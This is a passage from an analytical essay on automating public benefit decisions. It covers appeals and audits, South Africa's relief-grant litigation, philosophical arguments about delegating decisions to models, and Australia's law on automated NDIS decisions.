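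Counting errors treats them all alike, however, and some do much more damage than others. The earlier benefits example assigned a loss of 9 units to a wrongful refusal, 1 to a wrongful grant, and 0.1 to a caseworker's time on each case. If all 1,000 recommendations are refusals, the 50 errors produce a loss of 450 units without review. With review, 30 wrongful refusals and 19 wrongful grants produce a loss of 289, plus 100 for the caseworker's time, so review is worthwhile even though it reduces the number of errors by only one. If all 1,000 are approvals, an equally skilled caseworker's review raises the loss from 50 units to 201, before counting her time. An office with few good reviewers should therefore have them check refusals first.

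### Why most errors never reach an appeal

Whatever errors remain after review, the people affected may be able to appeal. Suppose that the model wrongly refuses 50 people, that one in ten of them appeals, and that 80% of those appeals succeed. Five people appeal and four win, so the appeals correct

0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of the errors.

The other 46 people still don't get the benefit. A tribunal that never rejected a good appeal would help only one more person, while getting twice as many people to appeal would help four more.

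People have many reasons not to appeal. They may assume the computer was right, miss a deadline, or be too ill or too busy looking for food to fill in a form. An applicant who doesn't know which record led to a refusal can't tell that the record was wrong. People also rarely appeal against a benefit they should not have received. If a county wrongly closes the teacher's report about Daniel, he can't be expected to challenge the decision, because he is seven and doesn't know the report exists.

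The outcomes of appeals are therefore a poor measure of a model's accuracy. If 19 of the people whom the office rightly refused also appeal, and all of them lose, the tribunal hears 24 appeals and allows 4, so it upholds 83% of the decisions it reviews. A manager could find this reassuring, even though more than nine tenths of the people wrongly refused never had their decisions corrected.

Appeals are still worth protecting. They give a person a hearing about her own case, and she may know facts that no auditor would find. Dedyaev describes them as the only built-in way to reverse a welfare system's drift towards control. If appeals work, the agency has to bear some of the consequences of its own errors, which gives it a reason to make fewer.

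### Samples, audits and reopened cases

To find the other 46 people, an agency can start by drawing 200 of the 1,000 decisions at random and asking experienced caseworkers to decide them afresh, without seeing the model's output. If 5% of all the decisions are wrong, the caseworkers should find about 10 errors, and the agency could estimate that the true rate is between roughly 2% and 8%. Unlike appeals, the sample includes people who would never have complained and people who received too much.

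Reviewing the sample corrects only the errors in it, but can reveal a pattern. An audit looks for the cause by comparing the wrong decisions, testing the software on invented cases and checking where the data came from. Perhaps 30 of the 50 wrongful refusals happened because an employment database still listed jobs that had ended. The agency can then search for every refusal that relied on an old entry in that database. If it finds 120, it can reopen them all and reverse the 30 that were wrong.

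| Method | Who has to act first | Wrongful refusals corrected, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual appeals | Each refused person | 4 |
| Random sample of 200 decisions | The agency | About 10 |
| Reopening every case with the same fault | The agency, once it has found the fault | 30 |

Reopening cases works best for errors with a common cause that left a trace in the records. It does not help the other 20 people in the example, whose cases went wrong for various reasons. Samples can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects only 3 of the 1,000 cases, a sample of 200 has about an even chance of missing all three. A complaint may be the first sign of such a fault, so somebody has to review the complaints as a group, which the Dutch city may not have been doing.

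Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because the government applied each tribunal ruling against income averaging only to the person who had appealed. A single successful appeal against the method should have led officials to examine every debt calculated that way.

Agencies have a financial reason not to correct errors that save them money. Dedyaev argues that what matters most in a welfare system is whether the state or the recipient bears the cost of its errors. Michigan's unemployment agency switched on its automatic fraud system with a single administrative decision, but reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

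### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how appeals can fail even for people who make them. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. To qualify, a person must have less than 624 rand a month in income or financial support.

People had to apply online, declare their means and answer a questionnaire. The South African Social Security Agency then ran two automated checks. In the first, it compared applicants with government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, to find signs of income or other support. In the second, it asked applicants' banks how much money had come into their accounts that month. Anyone with deposits above the threshold failed the bank check, whatever the money was for. If the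 two checks disagreed, the bank check overrode the database check.

Suppose an applicant named Thandi had no income, and her brother sent her 700 rand to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check would count this as her money. She could appeal online to a tribunal within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence that she had not given the agency when she applied, and the application form had no place for additional documents. The tribunal therefore could not consider her brother's message or the pharmacy receipt. With only the same record of 700 rand that the computer used, even an excellent tribunal could not have told her apart from someone who had earned the money.

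The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025, Judge Twala found much of the system unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. He held that the database checks unfairly excluded eligible people and that the bank check was irrational because it ignored why someone had received money. He ruled that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money that the person has a legal right to, so Thandi's 700 rand counts as neither.

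Twala also struck down the requirement to apply only online and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He lifted the ban by deleting "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence. The government had already conceded in court that the appeals were too narrow. The National Treasury argued that broader appeals would correct wrongful exclusions, but Twala objected that people in need would have to wait too long for them, and that a better appeal did not excuse using a check the government knew to be inaccurate.

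The judgment does not forbid automation. Twala agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments, and he accepted the online questions about money received. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley likewise writes, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. Gaffley attributes the drop in the number of recipients in 2022 to the new digital process, but that is only part of the explanation. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April, when the government also lowered the income threshold from 595 to 350 rand. A legal settlement later raised the threshold to 624 rand.

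Twala found the checks inaccurate and also concluded that the government kept using them to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people of the right age had incomes below the threshold, but it budgeted for 10.5 million. The Treasury denied this motive and said that the checks only excluded people who did not qualify. If Twala is right, better reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the agency did not want to find the errors.

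Twala gave the government permission to appeal (Damons, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, 2025), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). That cost helps to explain why the government is fighting the judgment, but it covers much more than correcting errors, since Twala also ordered a plan to raise the grant and the threshold.

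*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case told the court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. The court has not confirmed either number. A similar estimate in the High Court case, 35%, came from a 2021 report that inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, without a count of wrongful refusals. One would expect nearly all appeals to fail if the tribunal had to rely on the same faulty data, but a 99% failure rate could also in principle mean that nearly all the appellants were ineligible.

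The judges had still not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. Even if the government loses, Twala's order does not require the agency to reopen the applications that the two checks wrongly rejected. Someone in Thandi's position could bring the pharmacy receipt to her next appeal, but the order alone would not get her the payments she has already missed.

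## Moral arguments about delegating public decisions to models

South Africa's government lost in the High Court partly because it knew that its checks were inaccurate. If a model seldom made mistakes, the question would be whether a person should still make certain decisions. Some philosophers and lawyers think so, however well the model decides. Others reply that having a person decide helps no one if the person decides worse.

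An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. Nadia is an office cleaner whose shift starts at five in the morning. The bus company cancels the only bus that gets her there in time, so she resigns and applies for unemployment benefit. The rules exclude anyone who left work without good reason. The benefits office uses a model trained on past decisions, and almost the only information the model has about Nadia is that she resigned. It estimates a 94% chance that she is ineligible and refuses the claim. Anyone who knew about the bus would have said she had a good reason.

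### Accuracy, consistency and speed

The argument from accuracy is the simplest one for delegation:

1. Wrong decisions about benefits harm people.
2. The office should use the procedure whose mistakes do the least harm.
3. For some kinds of claim, a model's mistakes do less harm than caseworkers' mistakes.
4. The model should therefore decide those claims.

This could justify the system that refused Nadia, if caseworkers would have done worse across all claims. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq accepts that consequence. He points out that criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society tolerates some wrongful convictions. In his view, Nadia should ask whether the system was flawed, since a single error does not show that anyone wronged her.

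In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the inference that machines will decide better because people are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Judging whether someone had "good reason" is one example. A model that matches 95% of past decisions has learned what officials accepted, and those officials may have been too harsh. A defender of the model could reply that the office can ask experienced people to judge a sample of claims with all the facts, then score both the model and the caseworkers against those judgments. This works for Nadia's claim, on which nearly everyone would agree, but when a claim splits the panel, there is no agreed answer to score against.

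Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the case for consistency in *Noise* (2021). They call unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same "noise". The argument is that people with the same claim should get the same answer, but officials often give them different ones. A model with fixed settings can give the same answer every time, so a public office has a reason to prefer the model.

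The book's formula for error shows how far this argument goes:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgements around their average. Suppose Nadia should get $300 a week, and one caseworker would award $280 and another $360. Their average is $20 too high, and each award is $40 from that average, so the mean squared error is 20² + 40² = 2,000. A model that always awarded $320 would have a mean squared error of 400. One that always awarded $250 would be perfectly consistent but have a mean squared error of 2,500, which is worse than the caseworkers.

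Huq's example of noise comes from the American federal courts. After the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle which cases are alike, as Binns (2019) notes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, so someone has to decide. The model can't distinguish Nadia from a man who resigned because he was bored, and it wrongly treats them alike. Defenders of the model can answer that caseworkers who all know about the bus may still disagree, and that this variation is unjustified. To try to separate unjustified variation from variation that reflects relevant knowledge, an office could borrow a method from *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*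 (2026), which trained a model on each magistrate's bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, to see whether magistrates were consistent with themselves and one another. If such a model fails to predict a caseworker's decisions, she may be erratic, or she may be using facts the model lacks, such as the bus timetable.

People without an income cannot wait long, so an office has a reason to use a model that shortens the wait. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have a language model draft rulings on contested unemployment claims, with the aim of cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. At that pace, a referee could issue 96 rulings in eight hours instead of two or three.

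A refusal after five minutes leaves Nadia just as short of money as one after three hours. The faster refusal does let her appeal sooner, and it may free a caseworker to look into claims like hers, provided the office doesn't use the savings to cut staff. Speed is therefore a much better reason to automate grants than refusals.

### The general case for automated government

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies could use machine learning to decide individual cases within existing legal principles. Their argument is mostly legal, but there is a similar moral one. Public bodies already rely on junior officials, measuring instruments and general rules. This is acceptable if people with authority set the goal, the procedure is reasonably accurate, and others can check it. A model can meet these conditions, so delegating to one is not wrong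 in itself.

One objection is that developers have power over far more people than caseworkers do, and their mistakes affect more people too. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) gives the example of the company behind COMPAS, a risk tool that courts use across the United States. Its chief executive could change bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Previously, no single person could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

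Coglianese and Lehr's defenders can reply that this is a reason to supervise the developer closely, which is easier than supervising a thousand caseworkers. Nadia's office would currently fail that test, because nobody ever stated what counts as a good reason and the model learned a standard from old files instead.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* predicts that people may in time stop preferring human decisions and demand decisions by AI instead. That may well happen, but it would not show that they were right to change their minds.

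### The claim to be judged as an individual

Aristotle held that like cases should be treated alike, but he also wrote that some human behaviour cannot be judged rightly in general terms. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, develops the second idea, which he calls individual justice:

1. The state owes Nadia an assessment of her own case, without generalising from earlier ones.
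2. A trained model treats her according to what happened in earlier cases with the same recorded features.
3. Only human judgement can assess a case on its own terms.
4. The state therefore owes Nadia human judgement.

But caseworkers generalise too. One who thinks "people who resign rarely have a good excuse" is doing roughly what the model does. Huq adds that an office could give a model individual facts. In the earlier paper, Binns was thinking of models with a fixed list of inputs, but a current language model could read Nadia's letter about the bus, so the claim that only a person can consider an unexpected fact is much weaker than it was a few years ago.

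A difference does remain between the model's evidence and a caseworker's, as an example that Huq adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith shows. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes for that reason that the screen is blue now, and he is probably right. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have noticed if it were another colour. The 94% against Nadia is like the owner's evidence, because it would have been the same whether or not the bus company had cancelled the bus. A caseworker who checks the timetable has the friend's kind of evidence.

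Huq thinks this difference matters mainly for deterrence, which concerns the state, not the individual. He also notes that most government models make predictions instead of establishing past facts. But the office based its refusal on a past fact and blamed Nadia for leaving her job. It seems reasonable that the office should not blame her on evidence that would have been the same if she were blameless. This principle rules out the refusal as it happened, but it does not require a person to make the decision, since software that checked the timetable would also satisfy it.

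Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe the right to be treated as an individual, however accurate or fair they are. The argument relies on a theory of punishment, so it does not apply directly to decisions about public benefits.

### The duty to give reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) argues that institutions whose power people cannot avoid have a duty to explain their decisions. The argument rests on people's weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to those in power, plan around their rules and challenge their mistakes. The paper introduces this idea with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of. It argues that people cannot advocate for themselves in this way without explanations, and that the burden of providing explanations is tolerable.

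This would have helped Nadia both before and after she resigned. If she had known the rule beforehand, she could have asked her employer for a later shift. Afterwards, she needed to know that the resignation had counted against her and that a lack of transport could excuse it. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts who could explain how a system treats people in general. The duty applies equally to opaque bureaucracies, so a caseworker who writes only "not eligible" also breaches it.

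Lazar argues that officials owe explanations to the whole political community. Officials must have the authority to use their power and must keep it within agreed limits. Citizens cannot tell whether officials meet either condition unless officials can explain their decisions. So even if Nadia finds another job and loses interest in the refusal, her neighbours still have a claim to know how the office decides.

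Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. According to MINT's summary of the paper (2025), they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huq points out that states often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives no reason when it declines to hear an appeal. He adds that a model's designers had reasons for choosing its data and its target, so its decisions are not really made without reasons.

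Designers' reasons are of little use to Nadia, though. From "Past claimants who resigned were usually ineligible", she learns why the system works as it does, but not what she could say to win. A duty to tell claimants only what they need to challenge a refusal is cheaper and better targeted than a general right, and it avoids most of these criticisms. Under this duty, a model may refuse Nadia's claim only if the office can tell her which fact decided her case and what would change the result.

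### Who answers for the refusal

Suppose that a caseworker had signed Nadia's refusal after five minutes with the file. When the mistake comes out, her name is on the letter. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this caseworker takes the blame and so protects the system. An argument about responsibility follows:

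1. When the state wrongs someone, a person should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to blame people only for what they could have known and changed.
3. A model cannot answer for anything, and a caseworker with five minutes could have known and changed very little.
4. The office should therefore not let the model refuse claims unless someone with real control over it answers for the refusals.

This rules out having a hurried caseworker sign off on the model's decisions, although many people would regard her signature as the safeguard. It allows fully automatic refusals of benefits if, say, the head of the benefits office is accountable for them.

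Holding a named manager responsible for a model gives that person a reason to look for errors early. It also makes it harder to blame the caseworker, a risk Green sees in policies that rely on human oversight. The agency itself could apologise and pay compensation instead, but it would pay with public money, and the managers who bought the model may have left by then.

### Who chose the target and the threshold

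Under the delegation rule worked out earlier, whether a caseworker sees Nadia's claim can depend on how much worse a wrongful refusal is considered than a wrongful grant. Her claim goes to a caseworker if a wrongful refusal counts as nine times as bad, but the model refuses it if the ratio is only three.

The democratic argument starts from the premise that setting a model's threshold for refusing claims is a political judgement about how much harm to claimants a saving is worth. In a democracy, people the public has authorised should make that judgement, but developers or vendors often make it instead, sometimes without realising. The model should therefore not refuse anyone until an authorised body has approved its target and threshold.

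Caseworkers also apply thresholds, which nobody voted for either and which are harder to find. This partly favours the model, because a council can debate a published threshold of 0.967 much more easily than a caseworker's sense of when an excuse sounds thin. However, councillors may approve a figure that they don't understand. They would do better to see its effect on cases, for instance that 30 people like Nadia would lose their benefit so that the office could save a certain sum.

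The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) warns that officials tend to ask how to use a system before asking whether to use one. If the only vote is on the threshold, it comes too late to decide whether to use the system.

### Refusing people for what they may do next

Nadia's refusal was based on something that had already happened. Suppose instead that the office had refused her because a second model predicted that she would leave her next job within a year. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues against using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. Its argument does not cover software that applies written rules or imitates past decisions, such as Nadia's first model.

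"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that developers justify predictive decision systems by claiming accuracy, fairness and efficiency, that the systems fail on all three, and that the public should therefore presume them illegitimate until developers prove otherwise. The paper identifies 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examines eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. It reports at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in the table for each of the eight. The second and third columns give an assessment of how far each flaw depends on using a model.

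| Flaw | When a caseworker makes the prediction | If the model predicted its target accurately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Also a problem, but she can ask what would help | Remains |
| The target is a stand-in for what matters | Often a smaller problem, if she keeps the real aim in mind | Remains |
| Past cases differ from present ones | Also a problem, for example if she has just changed offices | Gone, until conditions change |
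| Much of people's future is unpredictable | Just as serious | Gone, but no model may ever get this far |
| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | Also a problem | Shrinks as errors become rarer |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Less relevant, since nobody chose her for her low cost | Shrinks, but people still need explanations |
| People change their behaviour to suit the test | Also a problem, as claimants learn what to say | Can return and make the model inaccurate |

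The clearest example of a flaw that people share with models is that neither can predict people's lives well. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. A formula that used two pieces of information did nearly as well as COMPAS, which used 137. If nobody can predict whether Nadia will keep her next job, a caseworker has no more right than a model to refuse her on that ground.

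The uneven errors arise partly from arithmetic. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those the second model labels "high risk" leave their next job, as do 20% of those it labels "low risk". If 50 people in the first group are labelled "high risk", 20 of the 60 who stay have been wrongly labelled, or 33%. If 25 people in the second group are labelled "high risk", 10 of the 70 who stay have been wrongly labelled, or 14%. People with the "high risk" label are equally likely to leave in both groups, but reliable workers in the first group are more than twice as likely to be given that label. A caseworker who sorted people in the same way would produce the same gap.

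The argument's weakness is that it mostly judges the systems against their developers' promises, whereas an office has to choose between a model and some alternative, and most of the seven flaws affect the alternatives too. Some of the evidence also comes from similar systems or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. The Colorado trial found signs that a risk score used as advice reduced harm to children. This partly meets their demand for proof, although advice is a borderline case of what they object to. They would reply that whoever introduces a new power over people should have to justify it. That is sound as a demand for evidence, and it would mean that the office could not refuse Nadia because of a prediction until it had shown that doing so achieved something.

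### What would remain if the model were accurate

If a model could read Nadia's letter, check the timetable and grant her claim, and it made one mistake in 10,000 claims, the objections about old data, missing facts and unpredictable lives would have little force. The objection to blaming her on the basis of insensitive evidence would no longer apply.

A more accurate model would not weaken the democratic argument, because someone must still decide whether a cancelled bus is a good reason, and accuracy cannot settle who that should be. Citizens would still need a way to check that the model was as good as the office claimed. The one person in 10,000 would still need reasons for her refusal and someone to answer for it. An office could meet all these demands while still leaving the decision to the model.

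The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they think this makes decision-makers take seriously what a decision means for the person being judged. A caseworker could lose her job and need the benefit herself one day, which can't happen to a model. The Prindle Institute (2026) raises a separate objection about prediction, asking whether a procedure that relies on people being predictable can treat them as free, even when its outcomes are fair. Refusing an applicant because she will probably leave her next job penalises her for a choice she has not yet made.

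The second objection also applies to caseworkers who make predictions, so it is a reason not to refuse anyone on the basis of a prediction, whoever makes it. The first does require a person to decide, but that could lead to more wrongful refusals. If caseworkers wrongly refused 50 people in 10,000 and the model wrongly refused one, supporters of the objection would have to tell 49 people that they had lost their income so that the decision could be made by someone who might one day be in their position. That is hard to defend for a rent payment, though it may be defensible for a prison sentence, where it matters a great deal that the judge feels the seriousness of the decision.

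### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions, but Huq finds no adequate justification for a general right to have a person decide. He argues that because people design every model, the right can only mean that a person looks at the case after the model has classified it. He also does not think this person will reliably help. In several studies he cites, when officials overrode a statistical tool, their predictions were less accurate than the tool's.

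He also doubts that human decisions respect people's dignity more than machine decisions do. Nadia might have to explain her finances to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and some claimants would find a machine less humiliating. He suggests instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the European right has failed on every ground offered for it, but wants the law to find other ways of supporting human agency. Shany (2023) tests the proposed right against considerations that have helped justify new human rights in the past, including moral claims and broad political support.

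Huq's criticism is strong against a promise that a person will review any decision on request. It is weaker against Nadia's claim, because Huq himself thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and whether she had a good reason to resign is partly an ethical question. However, he presents this as a technical limit, and he wrote before language models could draft a plausible ruling on good reason. If the limit is only technical, models will continue to overcome it. Anyone who thinks such decisions should still be kept from them needs one of the arguments about authority or answerability.

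He also warns that correcting individual cases can delay repairs to the system. The office can avoid this by recording why each refusal was wrong. Nadia's rent is due, so she needs her case corrected before the system is repaired.

### Letting the system grant and only a person refuse

Some of these arguments favour asymmetric delegation, in which the system may grant a claim in full but only a person may refuse or reduce it. A wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful grant. Fast decisions help people whose claims succeed, and a claimant who gets everything she asked for has little reason to complain that nobody considered her individually or explained the result. Wang and colleagues hold that imposing a burden needs more justification than offering an opportunity. Under this principle, the system would respond to the 94% by sending Nadia's claim to a caseworker, who could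 ring her and hear about the bus.

Huq considers and rejects a related idea, human review for people whom an algorithm decides against. He contrasts Catherine Taylor, a real woman who lost housing assistance because of a faulty background check, with hypothetical "Elizabeth Taylors" whom the system rightly refused. Both kinds of applicant will appeal, though wealth and education may determine who does, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them apart. If an Elizabeth wins her appeal, she may receive money that would otherwise have gone to someone needier.

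Asymmetric delegation avoids part of this problem because a person reviews every possible refusal without anyone having to appeal. The caseworker will still wrongly approve some cases and wrongly refuse others, so she needs the same working conditions as any other reviewer.

Binns also argues that uneven use of human judgement can itself be unfair. People with steady jobs and tidy records would get their money in minutes, while people like Nadia would wait weeks for a caseworker. An office could pay them provisionally while they wait, but it would lose money on some claims it later refused.

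The principle also needs two safeguards. First, an automatic grant must be reasonably secure. If software can later turn it into a debt, as Robodebt did with past payments, the claim has in effect been refused, but later and at a worse time. Second, the office must be able to tell which outcome is favourable, and in child protection it often cannot. Closing the report about Daniel would please his parents but might leave him in danger, so the principle does not justify automating either outcome.

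### When one person's grant takes another's place

Suppose Nadia applies for a training course with 100 places, and all 200 applicants meet the conditions. The system grants places to the 80 applicants with the highest scores, and caseworkers choose among the other 120 for the last 20 places. Formally, the system refuses nobody, but the average chance of a place falls from 50% before it runs to about 17% for those who are left. If Nadia is refused, a person will sign the refusal, but the system will have filled most of the places before anyone opened her file.

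When places are scarce, granting one automatically partly means refusing someone else, so the asymmetry between automatic grants and automatic refusals no longer holds. The office could have caseworkers compare all 200 applicants, but this is slow, and they may rank people no better than the model does. It could also use a partial lottery, which Wang and colleagues suggest for scarce goods whose best recipients nobody can predict. The system could then admit people to the draw automatically, and only a person could exclude them. Wrongly admitting 10 extra applicants would only lower everyone's chance from 50% to about 48%.

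A lottery is fair if the applicants have similar claims to a place. It would be a poor way to allocate beds in a homeless shelter on a freezing night, when some applicants could sleep on a friend's sofa and others would be outside. The office has to judge who needs a bed most, and once the system has given a bed out automatically, a caseworker can no longer give it to someone in greater need.

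## What the law allows public bodies to delegate

Some laws reserve discretionary decisions for officials, some restrict decisions that no person has properly considered, and some impose stricter duties on systems that could do more harm, so a model can satisfy one of these rules and break another. Few laws let software grant claims while leaving every refusal to a person.

### Why software needs a legal power to decide

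A statute usually gives the power to decide to a particular official, who may pass it on to staff. Software does not count as staff, so its output may have no legal force. Australia's tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that led him to believe a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the office later asked for more interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The ruling left the office free to claim the interest.

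Parliament can avoid the problem by expressly authorising the software. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note*, last updated in March 2026, is a guide for Australian agencies that want such a provision in a bill. An agency needs express authority if its system will itself make decisions under an act. The guidance also classes recommending a decision, summarising a file and matching data as automated decision-making, but it does not require express authority for them. A system whose recommendations staff nearly always follow can therefore have a great deal of authority in practice without Parliament having voted on it.

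The agency must also nominate, by job title, a person with ultimate responsibility. The act usually provides that a minister or chief executive "is taken" to have made any decision the system makes. The guidance weakens the nomination requirement by also allowing the agency to nominate an organisation with its own legal personality. A claimant would then know whom to sue, but no individual would have to answer for the decision.

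The second difficulty, which lawyers call fettering, can arise even when an official has authority to decide. An official fetters her discretion when she follows a fixed rule and refuses to consider whether a case deserves a different outcome. Suppose that, under the law, an agency "may" waive a debt in cases of hardship. The agency can adopt a policy of waiving debts for people who earn less than $30,000, as long as its officials will still consider the case of someone who earns $31,000 and has large medical bills. A program that rejects everyone above $30,000 cannot take those bills into account.

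The guidance gives other examples of decisions that call for judgement, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" or is a "fit and proper person". If a bill would automate such decisions, Senate committees will examine whether the software could fetter discretion by applying preset criteria inflexibly.

Fettering can also happen when a person officially makes the decision. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) quotes the Ombudsman of New South Wales, who considers a system's outputs unlawful if, after it is introduced, an official can no longer exercise genuine discretion or in practice stops doing so. A caseworker who could override the model but approves every result without thinking may therefore be acting unlawfully, although a claimant would find this hard to prove.

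An agency can also break the rule by failing to update its software when the law changes. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support. Parliament had given officials a choice about whether to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments as before.

### Australia's disability insurance law

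In August 2026 the Australian Parliament went further and authorised the automation of discretionary decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). Its agency, the NDIA, processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day (Parliament of Australia, *Revised Explanatory Memorandum*, 2026), which is too many to check by hand.

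The chief executive may arrange for a program to make decisions under certain sections of the act, and each result legally counts as the chief executive's own decision. These include "evaluative" decisions, which involve discretion, judgement or a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed programs to make discretionary decisions.

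The government's explanation is narrower than those words suggest. Before a program can take an evaluative decision, the chief executive has to write a "standard operating procedure instrument", a document that lists circumstances in which the answer is always the same. The program may then decide a case only if

- the case falls within the listed circumstances,
- those circumstances are objective enough for a computer to establish, and
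- the instrument prescribes the outcome.

If any of these conditions is missing, the case goes to a person. The government concludes that "truly discretionary" matters stay with people.

How well this works depends on who writes the list and how. Suppose Leo, a participant who manages his own funding, spends three months in hospital and claims for a support worker's visit 100 days after it. Since December 2026 participants have had 90 days to claim, and according to the Parliamentary Library, the bill allowed later claims only in exceptional circumstances. The memorandum gives the time limit as an example of something a computer can check. A computer can tell that Leo's claim is late, but deciding whether his hospital stay was exceptional takes judgement.

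The instrument could provide that the program pays valid claims made within 90 days and sends later ones, including Leo's, to a caseworker. If it instead provided that the program refuses every claim made after 90 days, Leo would lose his money even though the law has an exception for people like him. The second version would probably be unlawful, because the instrument must be consistent with how the law allows the chief executive to decide. But the software would work as specified in both versions, so testing it would not reveal the mistake.

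Somebody might notice the mistake by reading the instrument. The House of Representatives added a duty to publish it on the agency's website at least seven days before it takes effect. Elizabeth Watson-Brown (2026), a Greens member of parliament, credits her party with this change. A week is enough time for a disability organisation to read the instrument and complain, but hardly enough to get it changed. Brennan and colleagues point out that Parliament cannot veto the instrument either.

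#### How far automation may spread

Most of the sections that the law opens to automation from the start concern payments. The exception is section 33, which governs the content of participants' existing plans. According to the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, computer programs will use section 33 to sort supports into groups, but the Parliamentary Library reads the section as covering the approval of plans. The government's stated purpose is modest, but the act's wording, not that purpose, would bind a later government.

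The minister can add further sections to the list by legislative instrument, which Parliament can scrutinise. If a section involves evaluative decisions, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues object that this could in theory lead to the automation of the whole scheme. The government answers that it left sections off the list where it did not yet know how automation would work. That is a good reason not to automate those sections yet, but a weaker reason for Parliament to give up its vote on adding them, since it could amend the act once the plans were ready.

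The largest candidate is a new planning method, which the agency will introduce from April 2027. An assessor will interview each participant about the support they need, and the assessment will help determine their budget. Under the plans that Brennan and colleagues describe, staff could not change the budget generated with the assessment tool, I-CAN; they could only request a new assessment with different inputs. Participants would be in much the same position as older people under the aged care tool. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. This is the right test, but much of the new process was still undecided in October 2026, so the final version may differ from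 the plans they describe.

#### Who can correct the computer

The law lets the chief executive replace an automated decision that was not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new decision to the day of the original. Participants also keep their ordinary rights to have a decision reviewed. For most reviewable decisions, they have three months to ask for an internal review, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026).

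In the bill as introduced, only the chief executive in person could substitute a decision. Brennan and colleagues expected this to cause a bottleneck, and the volume of claims supports them. If the program wrongly refused one claim in 10,000, the chief executive would have 66 mistakes a day to correct. The bill also did not oblige the chief executive to consider a request for a substituted decision. A caseworker who saw that the program had wrongly refused Leo's claim would have had to tell him to seek a review, although she could have fixed the mistake in a minute.

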